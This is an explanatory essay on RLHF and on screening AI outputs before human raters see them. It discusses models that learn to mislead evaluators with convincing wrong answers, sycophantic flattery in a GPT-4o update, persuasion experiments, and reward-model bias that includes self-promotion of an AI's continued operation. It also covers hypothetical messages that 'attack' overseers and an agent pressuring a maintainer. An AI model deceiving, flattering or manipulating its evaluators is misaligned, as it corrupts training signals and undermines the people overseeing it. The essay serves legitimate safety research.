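# Screening AI outputs before human evaluators see them

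## What a human evaluator sees and how it becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly the large language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Nobody can write down a rule that separates helpful answers from unhelpful ones, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Training also reinforces the flaws in those judgments. An answer that flatters or misleads the rater can earn a high rating, and training then makes such answers more common. Screening is one proposed safeguard, in which a person, program or rule holds back or alters outputs likely to distort the rating before the rater sees them.

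### From two answers to an updated model

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimising the policy. The "policy" is the model being trained, which produces the outputs.

In an invented example, a user asks whether thawed chicken can go back in the freezer, and the policy produces two answers. The careful one is yes if the chicken thawed in the fridge, but no if it spent the afternoon on the counter. The other is confident but false: "Certainly, freezing kills all the bacteria." An evaluator (a person whose ratings are used to train or select an AI system) sees the question and both answers, usually with some written guidelines, and clicks the answer she prefers.

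The recorded data captures very little of what the evaluator was thinking. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that the datasets open to outside researchers typically contain the question, the two answers and the choice. Timestamps are common, but datasets rarely record how long the evaluator had been working or what she had just read. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) treats this as a core limitation of RLHF, since a comparison shows which answer won but not why. The record is the same whether the evaluator picked the confident answer because it was shorter, because she believed the claim about bacteria, or because her finger slipped.

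The reward model is a second model, which developers train to predict these choices. It assigns each answer a number r, and under the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two numbers fixes the predicted share of evaluators who prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that evaluators will choose each one half the time. If they choose the confident answer in 60 comparisons out of 100, the fitted gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41 in its favour. The reward model is used because people are slow to evaluate answers. Once fitted, it can score millions of answers that no evaluator will read.

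In the last step the policy generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy toward the high scorers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the standard objective as the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. A larger β means harder optimisation. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

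new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × r).

When there are only two possible answers, training multiplies the odds of the confident one by e^(β × gap), which is 1.5^β for a 60–40 split. If the starting policy gives the confident answer one time in ten, training raises that share to 46% at β = 5 and to 86% at β = 10. Real training only approximates this formula, but the formula correctly shows how a modest majority among evaluators can become near-uniform behaviour in the model.

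### Random slips and errors that outputs can cause

Evaluators make many ordinary mistakes. Casper and colleagues list lack of interest, fading attention and time pressure as causes, and note that paying per example gives evaluators a reason to cut corners. These mistakes do limited damage if they are unrelated to what the answers contain. Suppose evaluators would, on reflection, choose the careful answer in 80 comparisons out of 100, but one click in ten goes at random to the answer they would not have chosen. The careful answer then wins 74 times (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05 but stays positive, so training still moves the policy toward the careful answer.

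Experiments mostly support this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models trained with a quarter of their labels randomly corrupted scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, close to the result with clean labels. With half the labels corrupted, the score was 0.757, and with all labels random it fell to 0.532, about what guessing would give. Related evidence comes from training on automatic checks, where a program rather than a human compares a model's answer with a known solution. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such checkers, cites a model that reached 72% on a set of mathematics problems after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% when trained with clean rewards. Another model in the same line of work, however, collapsed at 30%.

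Real preference data may also be noisier than these experiments assume, and the noise may be less evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that about 4% of the labels in one widely used human dataset are noise, 39% in another and 48% in a third. It adds that the noise is concentrated in complex or ambiguous questions, so a reward model can memorise wrong patterns, which optimisation can then amplify. The high figures deserve some caution because some of the labels counted as noise may reflect honest differences of taste. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that some tasks have no single correct preference, since one reader wants detail and another finds it tiresome.

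In a variation on this example, evaluators would still choose the careful answer 80 times in 100 on reflection, but the word "Certainly" and the brisk explanation sway them, so they choose the confident answer 60 times. Nobody has been careless, and hiring more evaluators doesn't help, because a larger sample only measures the 60 more precisely. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that independent errors centred on the true preference tend to average out, while a consistent bias in one direction remains after aggregation, even if every evaluator works alone. Here the bias comes from the answer's confident style, which training can make more common.

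Casper and colleagues make the same distinction in their list of problems. They class simple mistakes as tractable within RLHF, but they class it as a fundamental problem that people can be misled and their evaluations gamed, because the reward model learns what people approve of and has no separate access to what is good. This can happen even if the model does not intend to deceive. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay on the human side of alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people want), points out that a system trained on human answers might have no notion of truth apart from what people rate as best.

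Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in how often a behaviour appears equals its covariance, across the starting policy's outputs, with the weight e^(β × r), divided by a normalising constant. A behaviour therefore spreads if outputs that show it tend to score higher than outputs that don't, and if the starting policy already produces it some of the time. If the starting policy almost never produces it, there is little to amplify. The researchers study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, and trace it to a bias already present in the comparisons, which optimisation amplifies. A similar result holds when developers generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one instead of training the model.

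The clearest demonstration comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, used a program to check the answers, and deliberately added faults to the program. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed final performance. Then they made the program accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began opening its answers with it and kept most of its arithmetic ability, but stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model drifted into writing code-like text that ended in an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker, according to Gupta and Joshi.

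The initial share of wrong verdicts did not predict these outcomes. A fault that the model's early outputs rarely triggered could still lead to collapse. How reliably the fault worked mattered more, since the model did not exploit a version that worked only half the time. These results concern programs with fixed faults. People vary, get tired and sometimes notice they are being misled, so the results apply to human evaluators only by analogy, though experiments with misled human raters suggest a similar pattern.

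A *judgment hazard* is an output, true or false, that makes an evaluator's rating a worse guide to what she would conclude on careful reflection. Philosophers call the result of such reflection reflective equilibrium. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes it as the answer a person would give if she had her biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge at hand and unlimited time to think, but acknowledges that the idea may not be well defined for actual people. It is clear enough for a question about frozen chicken. It is less clear for questions of taste or politics, so any claim that an output has distorted someone's judgment on them is less clear too.

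### Information hazards and the reasons to withhold an output

People who discuss screening often borrow the term "information hazard" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the possibility of its spreading, where the information "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom deliberately excluded false information because many of its harms are obvious, such as the harm of being told that a carcinogenic drug is safe. Manipulative AI outputs may be true, false or a mixture, so applying the term to them broadens his definition.

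Stretching Bostrom's idea is still useful because some of his cases show how a true statement can spoil a judgment. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated the percentage of United Nations countries that were African. Those who saw a higher number tended to give a higher estimate. The number was real and plainly irrelevant, and it made their answers worse. Bostrom calls this a biasing hazard. He also describes an evocation hazard, where a vivid description triggers mental processes that a dry account of the same facts would not, and an information-burying hazard, where irrelevant material makes the relevant part harder to find. An example of burying would be a long answer made up entirely of true sentences, with the one damaging fact in the ninth paragraph. A screen that checked only for falsehoods would miss all three hazards.

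Bostrom's catalogue covers much more than distorted judgment, and in practice there are three quite different reasons to withhold an output from an evaluator.

- The output distorts the rating. The confident chicken answer does this, and it is pleasant to read and endangers nobody in the room.
- The output distresses the reader. A graphic description of violence may do lasting harm to the person who has to read forty of them in a shift, even if she rates every one accurately. Bostrom's term is a psychological reaction hazard.
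- The output teaches something dangerous. His example of a data hazard is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An expert evaluator might judge such an output perfectly well, and the developer would still have grounds to keep it from her.

This section is concerned only with distorted ratings. Distress should be addressed by limiting exposure and giving evaluators decent support, and dangerous knowledge by controlling who has access. Neither remedy depends on whether the rating was accurate. The categories can overlap, though. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that sustained strain may change what evaluators prefer, and may change it in the same way for many evaluators working under the same conditions. They present this as a hypothesis to test and have no data for it yet. If they are right, some distressing outputs are also judgment hazards, but the ratings they distort are those of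 the outputs the evaluator reads next.

### Putting a screen in the loop

The concern behind screening dates to the 2010s, when writers on AI alignment began to treat the human overseer as a part of the system that could fail, and that a capable AI might have reason to make fail. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote of messages that could "attack" an overseer. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) drew a causal diagram of the feedback channel, which is the whole path from an output through the evaluator's judgment to the training signal. They marked the places where an AI system could interfere: the person, what the person observes, the data she provides, and the reward model that learns from the data. Most of their examples are hypothetical. In one, a robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils asks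 its supervisor a question so suggestive that the answer is bound to be "paper clips", and the reward model records a preference for them. Everitt and Hutter also noted that human oversight offers little protection once a system controls the data a person supplies, because that person is then no longer really in the loop.

A screen acts on one link of that diagram, the link between the output and what the evaluator observes. In its simplest form the arrangement is:

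policy → screen → evaluator → training signal → updated policy

The policy produces an output. The screen, which can be any person, model or rule, determines whether the evaluator sees that output and in what form. She rates what reaches her, and her rating trains the reward model. Medicine has long done something similar in double-blind drug trials, which Bostrom mentions as a way to keep biases out. A doctor who doesn't know which patients got the drug judges their recovery more accurately. But the doctor doesn't need to know who got the drug to judge recovery, whereas an evaluator needs to see at least some of the answer she is rating. Anyone building a screen therefore has four choices to make.

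One question is what the screen should stop. In the chicken example it could stop false answers, but a screen able to recognise those would already have done most of the evaluator's job. It could stop confident answers, but many of those are right. A useful criterion has to identify what distorts the evaluator's judgment without deciding the question the evaluator is meant to answer. It is also not obvious which features distort judgment. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that people might judge arguments better in calm, factual language than in language meant to stir emotion, but acknowledges that the reverse could be true.

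The designer also has to decide what the evaluator sees, called the *screened view*. This might be the original output, an edited version with "Certainly" removed, a summary, or nothing. Any change to the original changes what the evaluator is rating. If the screen trims the confident answer to "Yes, freezing kills the bacteria", the evaluator is rating a text that the policy did not write.

The screener can be a person, a model, or a fixed rule. A person reads the same outputs as the evaluator and can be influenced in the same way. A model can read every output without tiring, but its developers may have trained it on ratings with the same bias. A fixed rule, such as a length limit, involves no judgment, so outputs can't sway it, but it also can't weigh their merits.

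The remaining choice, which is easy to overlook, is what training signal a stopped output produces. If the screen simply drops the confident answer, the comparison disappears from the data, and the reward model gets no example of that kind of answer. The policy may well produce more of them later, and the reward model will have to score them without having trained on any, a case of what *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls distribution shift. If a stopped output instead counts as a loss, training pushes the policy away from whatever the screen catches, which may differ from what misleads people. If the evaluator rates an edited version but the original gets the credit, training can reinforce the words the screen removed.

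## Evidence that AI outputs can distort the people who rate them

The right design for a screen depends on how outputs mislead the people who rate them, which varies widely across published cases. Evaluators have approved wrong answers because the argument sounded right. Users have rated a model highly when it flattered them, and people have shifted their political views after a 15-minute chat with an AI. In another experiment, training went wrong even though the raters made sensible choices, and a screen can help least in that case.

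### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only makes it seem better. The study used two tasks with known solutions. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs to solve algorithmic puzzles.

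The models were small even for 2024, and the researchers trained them against stand-ins for human judgment. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's ratings of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model. A pilot study had found that evaluators mostly ran a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

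Human evaluators then judged the results. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
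|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the model's answers after it was trained, but the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first setting, their yes-or-no verdicts on the trained model's answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Evaluators were still making an effort. The programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

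Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had noticeable flaws, such as switching from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and the evidence it invented was more believable. Its programs also became harder to read, so the students evaluating them stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. But the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's program failed the first one.

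Three other researchers set out to build on this experiment and found serious faults in it. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passages. The model could therefore improve only by making its answers sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

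They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could read it, and let that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, the opposite of the original result. When they went back to the cut passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from the older model or from other details of the setup.

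This criticism has limits too. Chandna and colleagues reran only the Chatbot Arena setting and did not repeat the human study. In the programming setting, they found that the training code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of solutions, which might favour dense, unreadable code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the version of the critique posted on LessWrong, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. In a reply included in that post, Wen's side defends the cuts as common practice in popular training software and explains that the reward model did not see the passage because real evaluators have no time to check long documents.

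The dispute is mostly about how often ordinary training produces a misleading model. It does not undermine the human results, because real evaluators did approve more wrong answers, and Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The percentages in the table are best read as what can happen when nothing in training rewards being right, and they probably overstate what a careful developer would see. Wen and colleagues also found that a model they trained on the true answers misled people far less often when it was wrong, which fits this reading.

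This is the easiest of the published cases for a screen to handle, because anyone with more time than the evaluator can look up an invented quotation or run a program against a full set of tests. A screen based on warning signs would do worse, because training had removed many of the signs evaluators relied on. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input. It did little better than guessing on the model from this experiment, although a similar probe had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. A developer who tests a screen only on planted deception could therefore badly overestimate its detection rate, the share of judgment hazards it stops.

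### Answers that flatter

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. By 28 April, the company had begun to withdraw it. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

User ratings played a part at two stages, the first of which was training. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the update added a reward signal based on those clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

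The second stage was the decision to release the model. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The results of the company's standard automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response and released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

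This is a real case with a very large number of users, but it is a poor experiment. The account comes from OpenAI, which gave no figures and called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. Unlike paid evaluators, ChatGPT users rate answers to their own questions, often about their own lives, so the person being flattered is also the judge. Chandna and colleagues consider this difference important and regard the evidence for misleading behaviour as stronger for user feedback. Williams and colleagues have studied user feedback in their own training experiments.

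A screen would have struggled here for two reasons. First, flattery is a matter of degree. Telling someone that her business plan is promising may be accurate, and a screen that stopped every encouraging answer would have a very high false-alarm rate (the share of harmless outputs it stops). Second, the problem was a shift in tone across a huge number of conversations, which is easier to notice by comparing two versions of a model than by inspecting one reply. The expert testers seem to have noticed something like this, though they described it as a change in tone and style.

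The other difficulty is that users rate the product while they use it. A screen can withhold an answer from a paid evaluator, who doesn't need it, but a ChatGPT user would be left without an answer. The developer could show her the answer and give her thumbs-up less weight, but that would protect the training data and not her judgment.

### Persuasion by sheer quantity

Persuasion changes what people believe about the subject of an answer, while flattery affects how they feel about the answer itself. The experiments on persuasion are much larger and better controlled than those on flattery. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and preregistered their main analyses.

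In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The persuader was either a human or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

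The AI models moved people about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Ordinary online workers moved them 4.7 points, and the top performers in a persuasion tournament 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. After the debaters practised against the AI that had outperformed them and saw what it would have written in their place, they improved by a point, which could easily be chance.

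Another of the experiments is directly relevant to screening because the researchers limited the length and speed of the AI's replies. The AI normally sent replies of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI was held to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely (an R² of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit). The number of accurate claims predicted it less well (0.75). Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up.

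A cap on length is about the simplest possible screen, and these results suggest it would help. It would reduce the AI's effect to that of a well-prepared human debater, but the coached debaters still produced a shift of nearly 10 points. The cap also has a drawback, because participants who talked to the slowed AI rated its arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned less, by a similar margin.

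Fact-checking would probably help less than one might expect, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A screen that deleted every false claim would let through many true ones, all chosen to favour one side, and these would still persuade the reader. However, the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own. Slowing the AI down also changed other things, including how human it seemed, so it is plausible but unproven that the number of claims explains the persuasion.

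The fourth experiment tested the AI's effect on behaviour by letting people give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, while professional fundraisers raised it by under 7. In the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. An evaluator normally rates an answer straight after reading it, when any such effect is likely to be near its peak. Asking some evaluators to rate the same answers again weeks later would be a simple way to check for this, although a rating can also fall because the evaluator has forgotten good reasons for it.

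These results may not carry over to RLHF, because the participants were not grading the AI's writing and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. The researchers also measured movement towards an assigned position without assessing whether it was right, so some participants may have moved closer to what they would think on careful reflection. The closest match in AI oversight would be an evaluator who questions a model about its own work before grading it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the persuasion of human auditors as a risk but did not test it.

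### Bias that travels with quality

In all these cases, a better-informed or more detached reader could in principle have noticed the problem in the output or the model's general manner. *Alignment Tampering* (2026), by Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, describes a case where the evaluator's rating is correct, so there is nothing for her to notice.

Suppose a model gives sound advice about sore knees when it mentions Nike and careless advice when it doesn't. An evaluator compares one answer of each kind and picks the sound one. She doesn't care about the brand and may not even notice it, but the record includes only which answer won. After thousands of comparisons like this, nearly all the winning answers mention Nike.

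The reward model cannot separate the effect of soundness from the effect of naming Nike. Suppose it gives an answer q points for being sound and b points for naming the brand. If a sound answer that names Nike beats a careless one that doesn't in 90 of 100 comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model puts the gap between their scores at ln(90/10), or about 2.2. The data therefore fix only the sum, q + b = 2.2. Giving all 2.2 points to soundness fits the data as well as giving them all to Nike or splitting them evenly. Finding the right split would require comparisons in which the two features don't occur together, such as a sound answer without the brand against a careless one with it. The developer collects comparisons from the model's own answers, which rarely include such pairs.

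To test this, the researchers built such a model by training an existing language model to give two kinds of answer to requests containing the phrase "can you". Some answers were accurate and safe and repeatedly used the word "AI", while others told the user to do something harmful and left the word out. The researchers then ran standard RLHF, using the language model GPT-4.1 in place of most of the human evaluators.

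When GPT-4.1 compared two similar answers, it chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet in 41% of the comparisons it labelled, only the winning answer contained the word, while only the losing answer did in about 0.1%. Twenty human raters who judged 1,000 prompts in the same way produced a similar result, 36% against 1.3%. The reward model learned to favour the word, choosing the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of new pairs of otherwise similar answers. Over training, the share of the policy's answers containing the word rose from 19% to practically all.

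The word itself is harmless, but the researchers repeated the experiment with promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, with sexist, populist and militarist propaganda, and with passages in which the AI argued for its own continued operation. This time they had the policy write up to 16 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, rather than retraining the policy. All of these biases became more common.

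Fixing the reward model would not be enough. The researchers also tried four reward models that other teams had trained on other data. All four tended to give an answer a lower score for containing the word. Choosing the best of several answers still made the word more common, because the answers that contained it were better. This is another form of the covariance result of Shapira and colleagues.

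None of these answers has to be a judgment hazard under the definition used for screening, because on careful reflection the evaluator would still choose the sound advice about knees. The mistake happens later in the feedback channel, when the reward model infers the wrong reason for her choice. A screen that reads answers one at a time has no reason to block a good answer that mentions a shoe company. It would have to compare many answers to the same request and check whether some irrelevant feature appears mainly in the good ones. There are endless irrelevant features to check, and if developers already knew which one mattered, they would hardly need the screen.

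*Alignment Tampering* tests a detector that samples 512 answers to a request and checks whether they fall into two separate groups, one with high rewards and one with low. The detector flagged 50 of 200 requests for the doctored model and 2 of 200 for an ordinary one, so it can raise suspicion about a model as a whole. It was much worse at identifying which requests set off the behaviour. More than half of those it flagged were false alarms, and it missed 44% of the real ones.

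A screen would also have to catch a very high share of the tainted comparisons. In a further test, the researchers mixed these comparisons into ordinary data, and the bias grew strongly once they made up 5% of the total. In the main experiment they made up 41%. If a screen removed 90% of them and nothing else, they would still make up 6.6% of the remaining data. This calculation is rough because the ordinary data in the mixing test came from a different source, but it suggests that a screen could catch most of the tainted comparisons and still fail to prevent the bias.

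Even a perfect screen would remove good answers along with the bias. Three reward models designed to resist this kind of error showed a similar trade-off. With one, the final policy beat the starting policy in over 90% of comparisons, but the word "AI" appeared in every answer. With the other two, the word appeared in at most 59% to 67% of answers, but the final policies won only 64% and 70% of comparisons.

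How much this matters in practice depends on whether ordinary models develop such links between quality and bias. In the experiment the link was artificial, and the gap in quality between helpful and harmful answers was very large. When the biased answers were only slightly better, having the reward model pick the best of 16 still raised their share from 11% to 33%. With no difference in quality, the share did not rise. The researchers leave open whether the problem arises naturally. Small links seem likely enough, since a model may have learned its best writing on a subject from sources that share a political outlook or a commercial interest. However, nobody has yet traced a bias in a released model to this mechanism.

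### A stronger hazard that nobody has demonstrated

Christiano's idea of a message that "attacks" an overseer suggests a more dramatic worry, that an output could turn a careful evaluator against her task, so that she knowingly gives false ratings or helps the AI get around its controls. No study described here comes close to showing that. The evaluators in Wen's experiment wanted to find the right answer and had a few minutes to do it. ChatGPT users had no duty to be on their guard. Hackenburg's participants shifted their views by about an eighth of the scale on questions where reasonable people disagree, and gave away small amounts of money. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had put pressure on a real software maintainer, who refused to go along with it.

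The persuasion experiments offer mild evidence against the existence of such a message. If the models had found a new way to control people's minds, they should have remained more persuasive than human debaters when limited to 50 words at a time. Instead, the limit reduced them to the human level, so their advantage seems to have come from supplying more material than a person can type. However, the researchers had told the models to persuade with information, not to search for a short message that would overwhelm a particular reader. An experiment that tested this directly would be hard to justify ethically, and later models may be better at finding one.

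Misleading, flattering and persuasive answers do harm through the average of many ratings, so screening out most of them should usually prevent most of the harm. Biases tied to quality are the exception. But an output that could change an evaluator's loyalties might need to get past the screen only once, and a human screener would have to read it first.

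## Telling manipulation from legitimate persuasion

Suppose an evaluator believes that thawed chicken can never safely go back in the freezer. A careful answer explains why chicken that thawed in the fridge is different, and she changes her mind. Her rating is better as a result. A screen that blocked every answer likely to change an evaluator's mind would discard many of the answers most worth rating. The screen needs a test that can distinguish this kind of influence, which it should allow, from the influence of a word like "Certainly", which it should block.

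To tell manipulation from legitimate persuasion, Paul Christiano proposed comparing the evaluator's judgment with the one she would reach after ideal reflection. He and colleagues proposed another test, which compares her judgment with those she would have reached after reading something else. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, raised problems with both tests.

### What the evaluator would conclude with more time

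Using ideal reflection as a standard requires a practical definition of it. Traditional definitions of deception depend on the speaker's intentions, so they are hard to apply to AI models, because people disagree about whether models have intentions. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines deception and manipulation by their effects instead. A statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. It is manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. A rating is a choice, so this definition of manipulation is very close to that of a judgment hazard.

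True statements can fail this test. In one of Tarsney's examples, a carmaker mentions that its car won a safety award but not that a competitor's car won one from a more credible organisation. The test also depends on what the person herself would endorse, even if she would be wrong. If an AI model hid evidence about vaccine side effects so that people would reach the well-supported belief that vaccines are generally safe, it would still be deceiving them. Tarsney chose this standard because one based on what people *ought* to believe would let developers and regulators impose their own views.

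The conditions are only "semi-ideal" so that a researcher can approximate them and record what people conclude. A developer could give a few evaluators a day, access to a library and the strongest argument against an answer, then compare their ratings with those of evaluators who had three minutes. This would be slow and expensive, so it could only cover a sample of outputs, and the screen would have to predict the result for the rest.

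*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tried a version of this comparison for political opinions, using deliberative polls as a stand-in for careful reflection. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. In the study, 4,088 people each chatted with one of six AI models, including GPT-5. Most discussed proposals from a set of 65 taken from four American polls, while a control group talked about travel.

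AI conversations about the proposals tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the original polls had. The association was statistically significant for political questions (p = 0.02) and for questions about how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01), and it did not appear in the control group. But the average gap between Democrats and Republicans, which narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the original polls, hardly changed after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

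This method is better for checking a screen occasionally than for making its everyday decisions. It compares average shifts in opinion, so it can't identify which message misled a particular reader. It is also expensive, since the four polls involved 2,460 Americans. The results go out of date, and Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much since the last poll. They point out that an AI model might give people better information than the poll did and be wrongly marked down for it. They advise developers not to train models to match the polls, and to investigate large differences one at a time.

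### Recognising a manipulative message

Christiano's first test came up in the comments under a short story he had written about AI development going wrong. He imagined a future in which AI systems read most messages first and warn people about the likely effects. Dai gave the example of an attacker who tells an AI assistant to chat with Christiano, for years if necessary, until he adopts some ideology, without setting off his filters. Dai asked how the filters would tell this apart from an ordinary conversation about right and wrong.

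Dai guessed that the filter might have a model of what the real Wei Dai would say and flag anything out of character. Christiano preferred to judge a message by its effects rather than guess whether its sender was malicious. He argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. The simplest kind of attacker writes many messages, predicts how each would affect the target, and sends the one most likely to lead him into error. A defender who predicts equally well can foresee the same error and block the message, explain the mistake it would cause or, if it is a threat, help the target stick to his own policy on threats.

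If Christiano is right, a screen doesn't have to be much more capable than the policy whose outputs it checks. He supported the claim with a small model.

- X is the judgment a person would reach after ideal deliberation.
- X′ is the judgment she actually reaches.
- X″ is her AI system's best estimate of X, and the system acts on this estimate.

In RLHF, X would be the rating an evaluator would give on careful reflection, and X′ the rating she actually gives. An attacker sends a message M to distort X′, hoping to distort X″ too. Christiano claims that if the AI system knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't predict which way X″ will move.

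He left out the derivation, but it is short. Let K stand for what the attacker knows. X is a judgment under ideal conditions, so it does not depend on which message arrives, and the attacker's choice of M reveals nothing about X beyond what K already does. If the defender also knows K, it can treat the person's judgment as evidence produced under the influence of M. Its estimate will go up or down when that evidence arrives, but before then the possible changes must average out to zero:

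E[X″ | K, M] = E[ E[X | K, M, X′] | K, M ] = E[X | K].

M does not appear in the last term. Whichever message the attacker picks, the expected estimate is the same.

Suppose an evaluator would, on reflection, approve half the answers of a certain kind. Persuasive wording makes her more likely to approve each of them, especially the bad ones.

| | Plain wording | Persuasive wording |
|---|---|---|
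| She approves an answer that she would approve on reflection | 80% | 95% |
| She approves an answer that she would reject on reflection | 20% | 75% |
| Chance that the answer deserves approval, if she approves it | 80% | 56% |
| Chance that the answer deserves approval, if she rejects it | 20% | 17% |

With persuasive wording, she approves 85% of the answers instead of 50%. A defender who doesn't know about the wording would estimate an 80% chance that an answer deserves approval if she approves it and a 20% chance if she rejects it. Those estimates would average 71%, so the attacker would have raised the average by 21 points. A defender who knows the wording's effect would use the right-hand column, and its estimates would still average 50%.

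Christiano also argued that if the attacker can predict which way M will push her judgment, the defender knows that her judgment has become less informative about X. In the example, her approval raises the estimate from 50% to 80% if the answer is plainly worded, but only to 56% if it is persuasively worded. The rule fails, for example, if a message raises every rating by exactly five points, because the defender can subtract five and lose no information. But a message that does make the rating less informative is a judgment hazard by definition, so in principle a screen could use the model to test for such messages.

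Ordinary RLHF, however, has no equivalent of X″. Developers fit the reward model directly to X′, so nobody discounts approval that came from persuasive wording.

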